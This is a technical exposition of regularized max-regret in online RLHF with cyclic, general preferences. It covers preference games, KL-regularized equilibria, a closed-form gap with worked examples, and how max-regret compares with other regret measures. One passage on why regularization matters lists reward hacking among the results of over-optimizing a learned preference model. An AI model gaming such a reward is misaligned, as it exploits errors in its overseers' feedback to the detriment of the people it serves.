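# Regularized max-regret in online RLHF with general preferences: what it measures, how it is used and why theorists chose it

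## Learning from comparisons when preferences can form cycles

Regularized max-regret measures how well an algorithm learns from comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a language model according to people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Much of the theory of RLHF assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical quality, called a reward, and that people tend to pick the answer with the higher reward. Regularized max-regret does not require this assumption. It adds up, over the rounds of learning, how far the current model's score against the strongest possible opponent falls below that of an even contest, after a penalty for departing from the model that training started with.

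### From labels to a policy

A language model responds to a prompt x by sampling from a probability distribution over possible responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule for choosing responses a policy, written π. RLHF starts from a reference policy, π0, that already follows instructions fairly well. It is usually a model that developers have trained on example answers.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers collect pairs of responses with the winner of each pair labeled, fit a reward model to the labels, and then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They use comparisons because annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for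 RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes.

Developers can do all this with a fixed set of labels. In online RLHF the learner gathers labels as it goes, and each round runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Sample two responses to it, each from a policy that the learner has chosen.
3. Obtain one label, 1 if the first response wins and 0 if the second does.
4. Update the estimate of what people prefer, and with it the policy.

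The number of rounds is the horizon, T. The label is noisy, so if 70% of raters would choose the first response, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. It covers only the two responses compared, and the learner does not find out how either would have fared against a third. This restriction is called bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he plays. In practice, comparisons are collected in batches. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran three iterations, each with a fresh set of prompts, and took their labels from evaluation models because human annotation was costly.

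### What a reward cannot represent

To get from labels to rewards, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(a beats b, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(x, a) − R(x, b)]))

Two responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 gives the better response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

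Three responses a, b and c to the same prompt can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. These results require R(a) > R(b), R(b) > R(c) and R(c) > R(a), which no three numbers can satisfy. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a similar cycle. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit of the model gives all three responses the same reward, and so predicts a probability of 1/2 for each result instead of 2/3.

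Nobody has to be irrational for this to happen. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters, each of whom has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Rater | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | a | b | c |

Raters 1 and 3 rank a above b, raters 2 and 3 rank b above c, and raters 1 and 2 rank c above a, so labels from randomly chosen raters follow exactly the cycle above. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections, which Condorcet later turned into his voting paradox.

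It is harder to settle how much cycles matter in RLHF. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can reproduce the majority's choices if and only if those choices contain no cycle. It also proves that, with at least three raters whose rankings follow the random Luce model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Cycles among mediocre responses do not matter if the goal is only to find the best one. But a response that beats all the others is also rare under this model. With three raters, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

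Cycles look like a milder problem in real votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined votes for a selection of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes did not fit a total ordering, but one model still beat each of the others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested for cyclic patterns in a larger set of 57,477 Arena contests and warned that pooling votes across prompts and voters can itself produce such patterns. This is less of a problem for RLHF than for modeling a single rater, because a policy has to serve many people across many prompts.

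Language models that act as judges now supply many of the labels, and they are inconsistent too. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three since-superseded models compare long answers to questions, and found three-way cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, found that inconsistency generally rose as the compared models came closer in quality, which is when a learner most needs the judge.

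Chawla and colleagues tested whether some of this could be noise around one true ranking. Any model that adds independent noise, with the same distribution for every item, to fixed scores implies that if i tends to beat j and j tends to beat k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. In nearly every case across seven open-weight models and four tasks, violations of this condition were too large for such noise to explain, and they persisted when the wording and order of the options were held fixed. Such a violation rules out Bradley–Terry even if the preferences don't form a full cycle.

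### General preferences and the missing winner

The general preference model replaces the reward with a probability P(a beats b, given x) for every pair of responses, and requires only that P(a beats b) + P(b beats a) = 1. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which differences in reward determine all these probabilities.

When preferences can form cycles, there may be no best response. The natural candidate is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one more than half the time. The cycle has no such winner, because whichever response the learner picks, another beats it with probability 2/3.

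One could still pick a winner by how well each response does against the others. The Borda winner is the response with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen response, and the Copeland winner is the one that wins the most pairwise contests. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) object in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that copies can change both results. In the cycle, all three responses tie on the Borda count, but adding a duplicate of c puts b in the lead, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a criterion that depends on the number of near-copies seems a poor choice for RLHF.

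### The preference game

Dudík and colleagues proposed letting the learner randomize. The comparison can be treated as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a rater picks the better response. The first policy's payoff is the probability that its response wins, averaged over prompts and both policies' possible responses. The first policy, the max-player, tries to raise this probability, and the second, the min-player, tries to lower it. One policy's gain is the other's loss, so this is a two-player zero-sum game (strictly, the two winning probabilities sum to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each makes the sum zero).

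A policy's best response is the opponent policy that does best against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone. This game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. Dudík and colleagues call this policy a von Neumann winner, and Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that social choice theorists had long studied it as a maximal lottery.

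Such a policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Let v be the highest winning probability that the max-player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v is also the lowest winning probability to which the min-player can hold the max-player. Both players choose from the same policies and face the same raters, so the min-player can also guarantee itself v, which holds the max-player to 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

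In the cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each response with probability 1/3. Against an opponent that always answers a, it wins half the time when it answers a, a third of the time when it answers b and two thirds of the time when it answers c. Its overall win rate is the average of these, 1/2, and it is the same against an opponent that always answers b or always answers c.

Munos and colleagues show how differently a reward maximizer and an equilibrium policy can behave. In their example, three types of rater are nearly equal in number, and their pooled preferences again form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, one response gets a slightly higher Bradley–Terry reward, and a policy that maximizes reward without any penalty always gives that response. If the same type is slightly more common, the policy always gives a different response. When the rarer type makes up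 31.3% of raters and the others 34.3% each, some opponent beats the reward maximizer about 66% of the time. The equilibrium policy stays close to an even three-way split, and no opponent beats it more than half the time. The two approaches agree when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, because a Condorcet winner, if there is one, is also the unique von Neumann winner.

The equilibrium's payoff is an average. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that an average cannot distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that half the raters love and the other half hate. Regularized max-regret has the same limitation, as does every other quantity built on this payoff.

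In practice, developers penalize the policy's distance from π0, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the response divided by π0's, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. In the regularized game, introduced by Munos and colleagues, a multiple of the max-player's divergence is subtracted from the payoff and the same multiple of the min-player's is added. The game remains symmetric, so its value is still 1/2, and they proved that it has exactly one equilibrium. However, the guarantee now applies to the penalized score, so an opponent much further from π0 than the equilibrium policy may still win more than half of the actual comparisons.

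### Regret when nothing has a score

Regret is the standard measure of performance for an algorithm that has to act while it learns. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines, one paying a dollar with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and does not know which is which. Each pull of the worse machine costs ten cents in expectation, so if the gambler pulls it 30 times in 100 rounds, the regret is three dollars. A gambler who never learns keeps losing money at the same rate, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A good algorithm pulls the worse machine less often as it learns, so its regret per round falls toward zero.

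With a Bradley–Terry reward, the idea of regret carries over directly. Wu and colleagues take the policy with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty, measure how far the learner's policy falls short of it in each round, and add up the shortfalls. This requires both a best policy to compare against and a scale on which to measure the shortfall.

Early work on learning from duels assumed a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, and measured regret against it. When preferences form cycles, such a response may not exist. An equilibrium policy always exists, but it is too lenient as a fixed benchmark. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. The equilibrium policy is then an even mixture of the three. A learner that always gives a wins half the time against this mixture, so its regret is zero in every round. Yet an opponent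 that noticed this could always answer c and win two-thirds of the time.

So the opponent has to depend on the policy being evaluated. The policy that always answers *a* wins only 1/3 of the time against the best response to it, which is 1/6 short of an even contest. Over 600 rounds, those shortfalls add up to 100. The even mixture has no shortfall, because no opponent can push its win rate below 1/2. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, add up these shortfalls for the max-player's policy alone, with the penalties included in the payoff, and call the total regularized max-regret.

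## Defining the measure and computing it for one policy

Regularized max-regret starts from a score for two policies that answer the same prompts. Write P(π beats π') for the probability that a response from π wins against one from π', averaged over prompts, and KL(π, π0) for the divergence of π from the reference policy, averaged in the same way. The regularized objective is

J_η(π, π') = P(π beats π') − (1/η)·KL(π, π0) + (1/η)·KL(π', π0)

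The max-player chooses π and the min-player chooses π'. The objective penalizes each player for its own policy's divergence from π0, at the same rate of 1/η per unit. At η = 10, a divergence of 1 cancels out a gain of ten percentage points in win rate.

Notation differs between papers. Munos and colleagues write the regularization coefficient as τ and use η for a learning rate. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) write the coefficient as β in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Both τ and β correspond to 1/η in this report, so a large τ or β means strong regularization and a large η means weak regularization.

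### Symmetry and the value of the game

Swapping the players gives

J_η(π', π) = P(π' beats π) − (1/η)·KL(π', π0) + (1/η)·KL(π, π0)

The penalties cancel when we add the two lines, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two winning probabilities sum to 1, so J_η(π, π') + J_η(π', π) = 1 for every pair of policies. A policy that plays against itself therefore scores 1/2, however far it is from π0.

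The value of the game is therefore 1/2, by the same argument as without penalties. That argument uses the minimax theorem, which requires the score to be concave in the first policy and convex in the second. The score meets this requirement because the winning probability is linear in each policy and the KL divergence is convex.

### The gap and its sum

The one-sided gap of a policy is its shortfall from 1/2 against the opponent that hurts it most:

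gap_η(π) = 1/2 − min over π' of J_η(π, π')

The measure is never negative, because the opponent can always copy π and limit its value to 1/2. It is zero only if no opponent can push that value lower, which makes π the equilibrium policy. Lee and colleagues call it the dual gap, and Tiapkin and colleagues call it the worst-case suboptimality.

Regularized max-regret adds up the gaps of the max-player's policies over T rounds:

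max-regret(T) = gap_η(π_1) + gap_η(π_2) + … + gap_η(π_T)

Here π_t is the max-player's policy in round t. The learner also samples from a second policy for comparison, but that policy does not appear in the sum. Since no term is negative, a good round cannot offset the regret from a bad one.

Each gap uses the true preference probabilities, averaged over prompts and responses. Random noise in the labels therefore affects the regret only by changing which policies the learner chooses. The learner has no access to the true probabilities, so it cannot compute its own regret. Theorists instead prove upper bounds on the regret, or compute it in simulations where they have set the preferences.

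### The strongest opponent in closed form

The definition requires a search over every possible opponent, but with a KL penalty the search has an exact answer. Fix π and a single prompt. The max-player's penalty is then a constant, and the opponent chooses π' to minimize

Σ_b π'(b)·P(π beats b) + (1/η)·Σ_b π'(b)·log(π'(b)/π0(b))

The first sum favors responses that π seldom beats, and the second favors staying close to π0. Now define a policy ν that reweights π0:

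ν(b) = π0(b)·exp(−η·P(π beats b)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π0(b)·exp(−η·P(π beats b))

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives P(π beats b) = (1/η)·[log π0(b) − log ν(b) − log Z]. After this substitution the terms in π0 cancel, and the opponent's objective becomes

(1/η)·KL(π', ν) − (1/η)·log Z

Only the first term depends on π', and it reaches its minimum of zero when π' = ν. So ν is the unique best response to π, and the gap is

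gap_η(π) = 1/2 + KL(π, π0)/η + (1/η)·log Σ_b π0(b)·exp(−η·P(π beats b))

With many prompts, the calculation has to be done separately for each prompt before the results are averaged. Taking one logarithm of an averaged sum would give a different number.

The same algebra gives a shorter expression for the gap. An opponent that copies π scores 1/2, and by the rewritten objective this is exactly (1/η)·KL(π, ν) less than the best response ν scores. The gap is therefore the KL divergence of π from its best response, divided by η. Tiapkin and colleagues use this identity to track how a policy improves during training.

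### A cycle worked through

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8, and π0 gives each response with probability 1/3. A policy that always answers A wins with probability 0.5 against A, 0.8 against B and 0.2 against C. Its divergence from π0 is log 3, or about 1.10. Without regularization, the best response to this policy is to always answer C, and the gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30.

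At η = 10, Z is (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻²)/3, or about 0.0475. The three terms of the closed form are 0.5, 0.110 and −0.305, which add up to a gap of about 0.305. At η = 1 they are 0.5, 1.099 and −0.470, for a gap of about 1.13. The table splits each gap into the part due to losing comparisons and the part due to the difference between the two players' penalties.

| η | Best response (A / B / C) | Win rate of "always A" | Shortfall in win rate | Net penalty | Gap |
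|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% / 0% / 100% | 20.0% | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 4.7% / 0.2% / 95.0% | 21.6% | 0.284 | 0.021 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 32.4% / 24.0% / 43.7% | 44.1% | 0.059 | 1.069 | 1.128 |

The gap can exceed 1 because the penalty has no upper limit, although a win rate can fall short of 1/2 by at most 1/2. At η = 1, the strongest opponent stays close to π0 and has a penalty of only 0.03, while "always A" has a penalty of 1.10. "Always A" loses 56% of its comparisons with this opponent, and nearly all of its gap comes from the penalty for never choosing B or C.

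More generally, Z always lies between exp(−η) and 1, so the gap is within 1/2 of KL(π, π0)/η. That ratio can be large for language models. Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456.4 between two of Google's Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. If one were the policy and the other the reference, with a divergence of that size, the gap would be at least 4 even at η = 100.

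The uniform policy beats each response with probability (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5. Every exponential in Z is then exp(−η/2), so the last term of the closed form is −1/2 for any η. The divergence is zero because the policy equals π0, and the gap is zero too. Both values depend on π0. If the reference gave A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the uniform policy would still beat each response with probability 0.5, but its divergence and its gap at η = 1 would both be 0.057, and the best response to it would be π0 itself.

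Computing a gap does not require knowing the equilibrium, since the value of the game is always 1/2. Finding the equilibrium is harder. Wu and colleagues show that the equilibrium policy π\* has probabilities proportional to π0(a)·exp(η·P(a beats π\*)), so π\* appears on both sides of the equation. In their simulations, Lee and colleagues found that solving this equation directly was very unstable when η was large, so they raised η in steps and solved the equation again at each step.

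A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over. One can instead sample responses from π0 and average exp(−η·P(π beats b)) over them, but the logarithm of a sample average is too low in expectation, which makes the estimated gap too small. The problem grows with η, because a few responses that beat π dominate the sum. Even in the cycle, C accounts for 95% of Z at η = 10, although π0 produces it only a third of the time. Random errors in the estimated winning probabilities raise the estimated gap, because they raise the average of the exponentials.

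### Why regularize the target

Without a penalty, a preference game can have many equilibria. If the cycle contains two identical copies of C, any division of C's probability between them is an equilibrium. With the KL penalty, the copies share that probability in the same ratio as under π0, and the equilibrium is always unique. In a zero-sum game, any two equilibrium policies are best responses to each other as well as to themselves. The closed form shows that each policy has only one best response, so the two must be the same.

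The penalty also keeps the equilibrium random. Suppose there are only two responses and the first beats the second with probability 0.8, while π0 gives each half the time. The unregularized equilibrium always gives the first, whereas the regularized one gives it e^(0.3η) times as often as the second, which is 57% of the time at η = 1 and 95% at η = 10. Wu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy's probability for any response is between exp(−η) and exp(η) times the reference's, so every response that π0 can give keeps a positive probability. Ye and colleagues consider a random policy a more accurate picture of how language models generate text. Horwitz and colleagues identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often but not always.

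The practical reason to regularize is that learned preferences contain errors. A learner has to estimate P from a limited number of labels, and Ye and colleagues point out that a preference model trained on responses from π0 often does poorly on responses unlike them. Munos and colleagues argue that preference models depend less than reward models on which responses were in the training data, but they accept that with finite data the accuracy still varies across responses. A policy optimized heavily to win will shift toward responses that the model wrongly favors. Lee and colleagues list reward hacking, loss of diversity and hallucinated text as the usual results.

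Ye and colleagues cite an RLHF training run in which the policy drifted so far that the average ratio of its probability to the reference's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Wu and colleagues' bound rules out such a ratio for any equilibrium policy when η is below 25.

These arguments are stronger for a penalty during training than for one in the measure, because max-regret uses the true preference probabilities, which contain no estimation error to exploit. But those probabilities describe what the raters choose, and Ye and colleagues note that raters may be unrepresentative, hurried or careless. They interpret η as how much the developer trusts the source of the preferences. Munos and colleagues add that a developer may need to stay close to a policy already known to be safe, which would be a reason for the penalty even if the raters were perfect.

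Regularizing the measure also keeps it consistent with the learner's objective. In the example with two responses, a learner at the regularized equilibrium for η = 1 has an unregularized gap of 0.128. An unregularized measure would add that amount in every round, so the regret would grow forever even though the learner had met its objective.

### Penalties other than KL

Lee and colleagues define the measure for any strongly convex penalty ψ:

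J_η(π, π') = P(π beats π') − (1/η)·ψ(π) + (1/η)·ψ(π')

with ψ averaged over prompts. Strong convexity means that a mixture of two policies has a penalty lower than the average of their penalties, by a margin that grows with the squared distance between them. For an even mixture of p and q, the condition is

ψ((p + q)/2) ≤ (ψ(p) + ψ(q))/2 − (m/8)·‖p − q‖²

where m > 0 is the strength of the convexity and ‖p − q‖ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The KL divergence satisfies this with m = 1.

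The symmetry proof also works for other penalties, since it only requires both players to have the same penalty. The value is still 1/2, and the gap and the regret are defined the same way. But the exponential formula for the best response no longer applies, so one has to solve the opponent's problem separately for each penalty.

A lower bound replaces the exact identity. As a function of the opponent's policy, the score is strongly convex with strength m/η and has its minimum at the best response. If the opponent copies π instead, the score therefore rises by at least m/(2η) times the squared distance between π and the best response, averaged over prompts. Since the score is 1/2 when the opponent copies π, the gap is at least this large. For "always A" at η = 1, the distance is 1.35, the bound is 0.92 and the true gap is 1.13.

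Researchers have reasons to use penalties other than the KL divergence. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that the chi-squared divergence limits over-optimization, and that Tsallis entropy can encourage policies that use only a few responses. The choice of penalty can also determine whether the equilibrium is random. If we replace the KL divergence in the two-response example with half the sum of squared differences from π0, the equilibrium gives the better response with probability 0.5 + 0.15η, which reaches 1 at η = 10/3. The equilibrium is still unique because this penalty is strongly convex, but strong convexity alone doesn't keep it random.

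### What to fix before comparing numbers

For given raters and a given form of penalty, a gap or a regret still depends on four choices:

- The regularization parameter η. The same policy in the same cycle has a gap of 0.305 at η = 10, 1.13 at η = 1 and about 11 at η = 0.1.
- The reference policy π0. If π0 gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the gap of "always A" at η = 1 falls from 1.13 to 0.72, though nothing about the policy or the raters has changed.
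- The distribution of prompts. The gap is an average, so a policy that always answers A on a tenth of prompts and plays the equilibrium on the rest has a gap of 0.03 at η = 10.
- The allowed opponents. The definition takes the minimum over all of them, and a smaller set can only make the gap look smaller. A test against a few existing models therefore gives a lower bound.

Ye et al. and Wu et al. allow only policies that can give the same responses as π0. An opponent that used any other response would have an infinite divergence, so a response that π0 never gives cannot count against the learner, however good it is. A response that π0 gives very rarely counts almost as little. Suppose the cycle also includes a response D that always beats A, and π0 gives D once in a million answers. At η = 10, the best-response policy against "always A" still gives D only about once in 47,000 answers.

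## Choosing between max-regret and full regret

Max-regret evaluates only the max-player's policies, and the opponent can change each round. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues treat each of these features as a choice. A regret measure can evaluate the max-player alone or both players, and it can compare them with one opponent for all T rounds or with a new best response in each round.

Let π_t be the max-player's policy in round t and ρ_t the min-player's, and let p and q be any competing policies. The two choices give four measures:

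| Name in the appendix | Players scored | Compared with | Regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-Nash | Both | One fixed policy for each player | max over p, q of Σ_t [J_η(p, ρ_t) − J_η(π_t, q)] |
| Average-Best-Response (full regret) | Both | New best responses each round | Σ_t max over p, q of [J_η(p, ρ_t) − J_η(π_t, q)] |
| Max-Nash | Max-player | One fixed opponent | max over q of Σ_t [1/2 − J_η(π_t, q)] |
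| Max-Best-Response (max-regret) | Max-player | A new best response each round | Σ_t max over q of [1/2 − J_η(π_t, q)] |

The fixed and best-response versions differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. The fixed version uses the one opponent that does best over the whole run. The best-response version uses the best opponent for each round, so it is always at least as large.

Some of the names are easy to misread. "Average" regret is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, without dividing by two. In "Nash" regret, the opponent is the single policy that would have done best in hindsight against the whole sequence, rather than the Nash equilibrium.

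*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses "Nash regret" differently, to mean the value of the game minus the payoff the learner receives against an opponent it does not control. This measure would be useless for a policy that plays against a copy of itself, because such a policy always scores 1/2 and so has no regret, however easy it is to beat. The measure equals unregularized max-regret if the opponent plays a best response every round. Zhang allows such opponents, but an RLHF learner cannot sample from one, because finding a best response requires the true preferences. The paper's bound, which grows only as log²T for any fixed game, therefore does not carry over to max-regret.

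The four measures come from different lines of research. Lee and colleagues trace Average-Nash regret to a 1999 paper by Freund and Schapire and later research on learning in games. Zhang and colleagues brought this approach to language models with Iterative Nash Policy Optimization. Full regret is common in work on games with unknown payoffs. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) and *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both use it for KL-regularized games. Max-regret comes from self-play reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use it for online RLHF, where developers deploy only the max-player's policy. Lee and colleagues do not name any work that relies on Max-Nash regret.

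### Scoring the second player

Full regret is the sum of the two players' one-sided gaps. To see this, take a single round. Only the first term of J_η(p, ρ_t) − J_η(π_t, q) depends on p and only the second depends on q, so we can maximize them separately:

full regret in round t = max over p of J_η(p, ρ_t) − min over q of J_η(π_t, q)

The symmetry of the game gives J_η(p, ρ_t) = 1 − J_η(ρ_t, p). The first term is therefore 1 minus the lowest score to which any opponent can hold ρ_t, which is 1/2 + gap_η(ρ_t). The second term is 1/2 − gap_η(π_t) by the definition of the gap. Subtracting leaves

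full regret in round t = gap_η(π_t) + gap_η(ρ_t)

Summing over the rounds gives max-regret plus the corresponding sum for the min-player. The argument also works when the maximum is taken over the sum, so Average-Nash regret is the sum of the two players' Max-Nash regrets.

Since no gap is negative, full regret is never smaller than max-regret, so any upper bound on full regret also bounds max-regret. A bound on max-regret gives a similar bound on full regret only if the second policy is good as well. If the second policy is a copy of the first, full regret is exactly twice max-regret. Ye and colleagues use this fact to turn a main policy with a gap of ε into a pair of policies with a combined gap of at most 2ε.

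The two measures can give completely different results when the second policy is not a copy of the first. Suppose A beats B and C with probability 0.8 each, B and C are evenly matched, π0 is uniform and η = 10. The equilibrium policy chooses A about 91% of the time, and B and C about 4.5% each. Now suppose the learner has found this policy but still draws the second response in each pair from π0.

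The main policy has no gap, so max-regret stops growing. The reference policy beats A with probability (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.3, and it beats B and C with probability 0.6 each. Its divergence from itself is zero, so the closed form gives

gap_η(π0) = 1/2 + (1/10)·log[(e⁻³ + 2e⁻⁶)/3] ≈ 0.0996

Full regret grows by this amount every round, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. A better main policy cannot reduce this growth, because it comes entirely from the second policy.

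In every round, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues draws the first response from its current estimate of the equilibrium policy and the second from π0. They prove that its max-regret grows only logarithmically with T. If π0 is treated as the second player, the algorithm's full regret grows in proportion to T unless π0 is already the equilibrium.

Whether that growth matters depends on who reads the second response. Paid raters can compare a good answer with a mediocre one without harming anyone who needed a good answer. But if the comparisons come from users of a live product, some of those users get the mediocre answer, and max-regret doesn't count that harm.

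Full regret, like max-regret, can leave out the cost of exploration. In each round, the algorithms of Yang and colleagues and Nayak and colleagues compute an equilibrium pair from the estimated payoffs. They collect data by matching each equilibrium policy with a newly computed exploratory policy, but their regret is computed only for the equilibrium pair. In a preference game with a symmetric preference model, the two equilibrium policies are the same, so full regret in this sense is twice max-regret. By the same reasoning, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues has logarithmic full regret if the second player is taken to be a copy of the main policy. A full-regret figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policy counts as ρ_t.

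With that definition, Nayak and colleagues prove two strong bounds on full regret for payoffs that are linear in d known features of each pair of responses. One is of order η·d²·log²T, and the other is of order d·√T·log T and does not depend on η. Their algorithm uses two comparisons per round. Both bounds also apply to max-regret, because it is never larger than full regret.

The two papers also divide full regret between the players differently. Yang and colleagues measure each player's regret from the value of the game, as in the proof above. Nayak and colleagues measure it from the score of the match, J_η(π_t, ρ_t), and call each part the exploitability of that player's policy. The total is the same, but each part depends on both policies. In the example, the equilibrium policy happens to be the best response to π0 and scores 0.5996 against it. The min-player's part is zero and the max-player's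 is 0.0996, so all of the regret is assigned to the max-player, whose policy is already optimal. To judge the main policy on its own, one has to measure from the value of the game, 1/2.

### A fixed opponent or a new one each round

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. Without regularization, a learner that answers A, B and C in rotation, one per round, has zero Max-Nash regret after any number of complete rotations. An opponent that always answers C wins 80% of the time in the A rounds, 20% in the B rounds and 50% in the C rounds, an average of 50%. Any other fixed response, or any mixture of responses, also averages 50%.

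An opponent that can change every round plays C against A, A against B and B against C, and wins each round with probability 0.8. The learner's unregularized max-regret is therefore 0.3T, and its policy is no better in the last round than in the first.

Regularization narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. At η = 10, each single-response policy has a penalty of about 0.11. The strongest fixed opponent is π0, because it has no penalty and no fixed policy can win more than half the comparisons over a rotation. Max-Nash regret therefore grows by 0.11 per round, entirely because of the penalty, while max-regret grows by 0.305 per round, the gap already computed for "always A".

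The table gives all four measures per round for both learners at η = 10. The second learner draws both responses from its rotating policy.

| Learner | Max-Nash | Max-regret | Average-Nash | Full regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At equilibrium, second response from π0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Rotates through the cycle | 0.110 | 0.305 | 0.220 | 0.610 |

Max-regret is smaller than Average-Nash regret for the first learner and larger for the second, so a bound on either does not give a bound on the other.

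Learning algorithms can behave much like the rotating learner. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, studied optimistic multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions that have done well so far and gives extra weight to the latest result. Its regret against a fixed comparator grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Yet for any T, they found an unregularized game with two actions per player in which the players' gaps sum to at least order T/log T, almost as bad as not learning at all. The algorithm stays far from equilibrium for a large share of the run, even though both players receive exact payoffs.

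A bound on fixed-opponent regret is still useful if a developer can deploy the average of the policies from all rounds. The rotating learner's average is the uniform policy, which is the equilibrium. But the bound doesn't guarantee the quality of the policy from any particular round. Whenever the developer stops the rotating learner, its current policy loses 80% of its comparisons with some opponent.

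### Is it external and swap regret?

Lee and colleagues remark that the fixed and best-response versions are classically called external and internal (swap) regret. They are right about the fixed version, since external regret compares a player's results with those of the best single action or policy for the whole run.

Swap regret uses a replacement rule as its comparator, such as "whenever you answered A, answer C instead", and applies the same rule in every round. Internal regret allows only one such replacement. The comparator in max-regret, by contrast, can change every round, even if the player's action stays the same. Regret against a changing comparator is usually called dynamic regret. Cai and colleagues call it worst-case dynamic regret when the comparator is the best one in each round. They prove that the sum of both players' gaps equals the sum of their worst-case dynamic regrets,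 so full regret is a form of dynamic regret.

The rotating learner playing against a copy of itself does not show the difference. The copy's answer can be inferred from the learner's own, so the rule "replace A with C, B with A and C with B" gains 0.3 in every round, as much as a free choice would.

A guarantee on swap regret does not automatically give one on max-regret. If the main policy rotates and the second policy is uniform, both players have zero swap regret, but unregularized max-regret is still 0.3T. No replacement rule helps the main player, because every response wins half the time against a uniform opponent. None helps the second player either, because its responses are unrelated to the main player's and any substitute would also win half the time over a full rotation.

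### Both responses count in dueling bandits

In dueling bandits, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees which one wins. Research on this problem normally scores both actions, which suits its original applications. Dudík and colleagues give the example of a search engine that mixes results from two rankings and tracks which results users click. Because users see results from both rankings, a bad second ranking makes the service worse.

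They compare both actions with a single policy, fixed for all rounds. Their payoffs run from −1 to 1. Converted to winning probabilities, and averaged over the learner's random choices, their regret is

max over p of Σ_t [(P(p beats π_t) − 1/2) + (P(p beats ρ_t) − 1/2)]

Average-Nash regret allows a different comparator for each player, so it can be much larger than this quantity. The two are equal only if the same p is best against both players, although Lee and colleagues call Average-Nash regret "precisely" this quantity.

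Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, let the comparator change every round but still compare both actions with the same one. They call the result best-response regret and prove that, up to a term of order √T for random variation, it is at least as large as the regret of Dudík and colleagues. But it differs from full regret. A comparator's average advantage over π_t and ρ_t equals its advantage over an even mixture of the two, so in each round best-response regret is twice the unregularized gap of that mixture.

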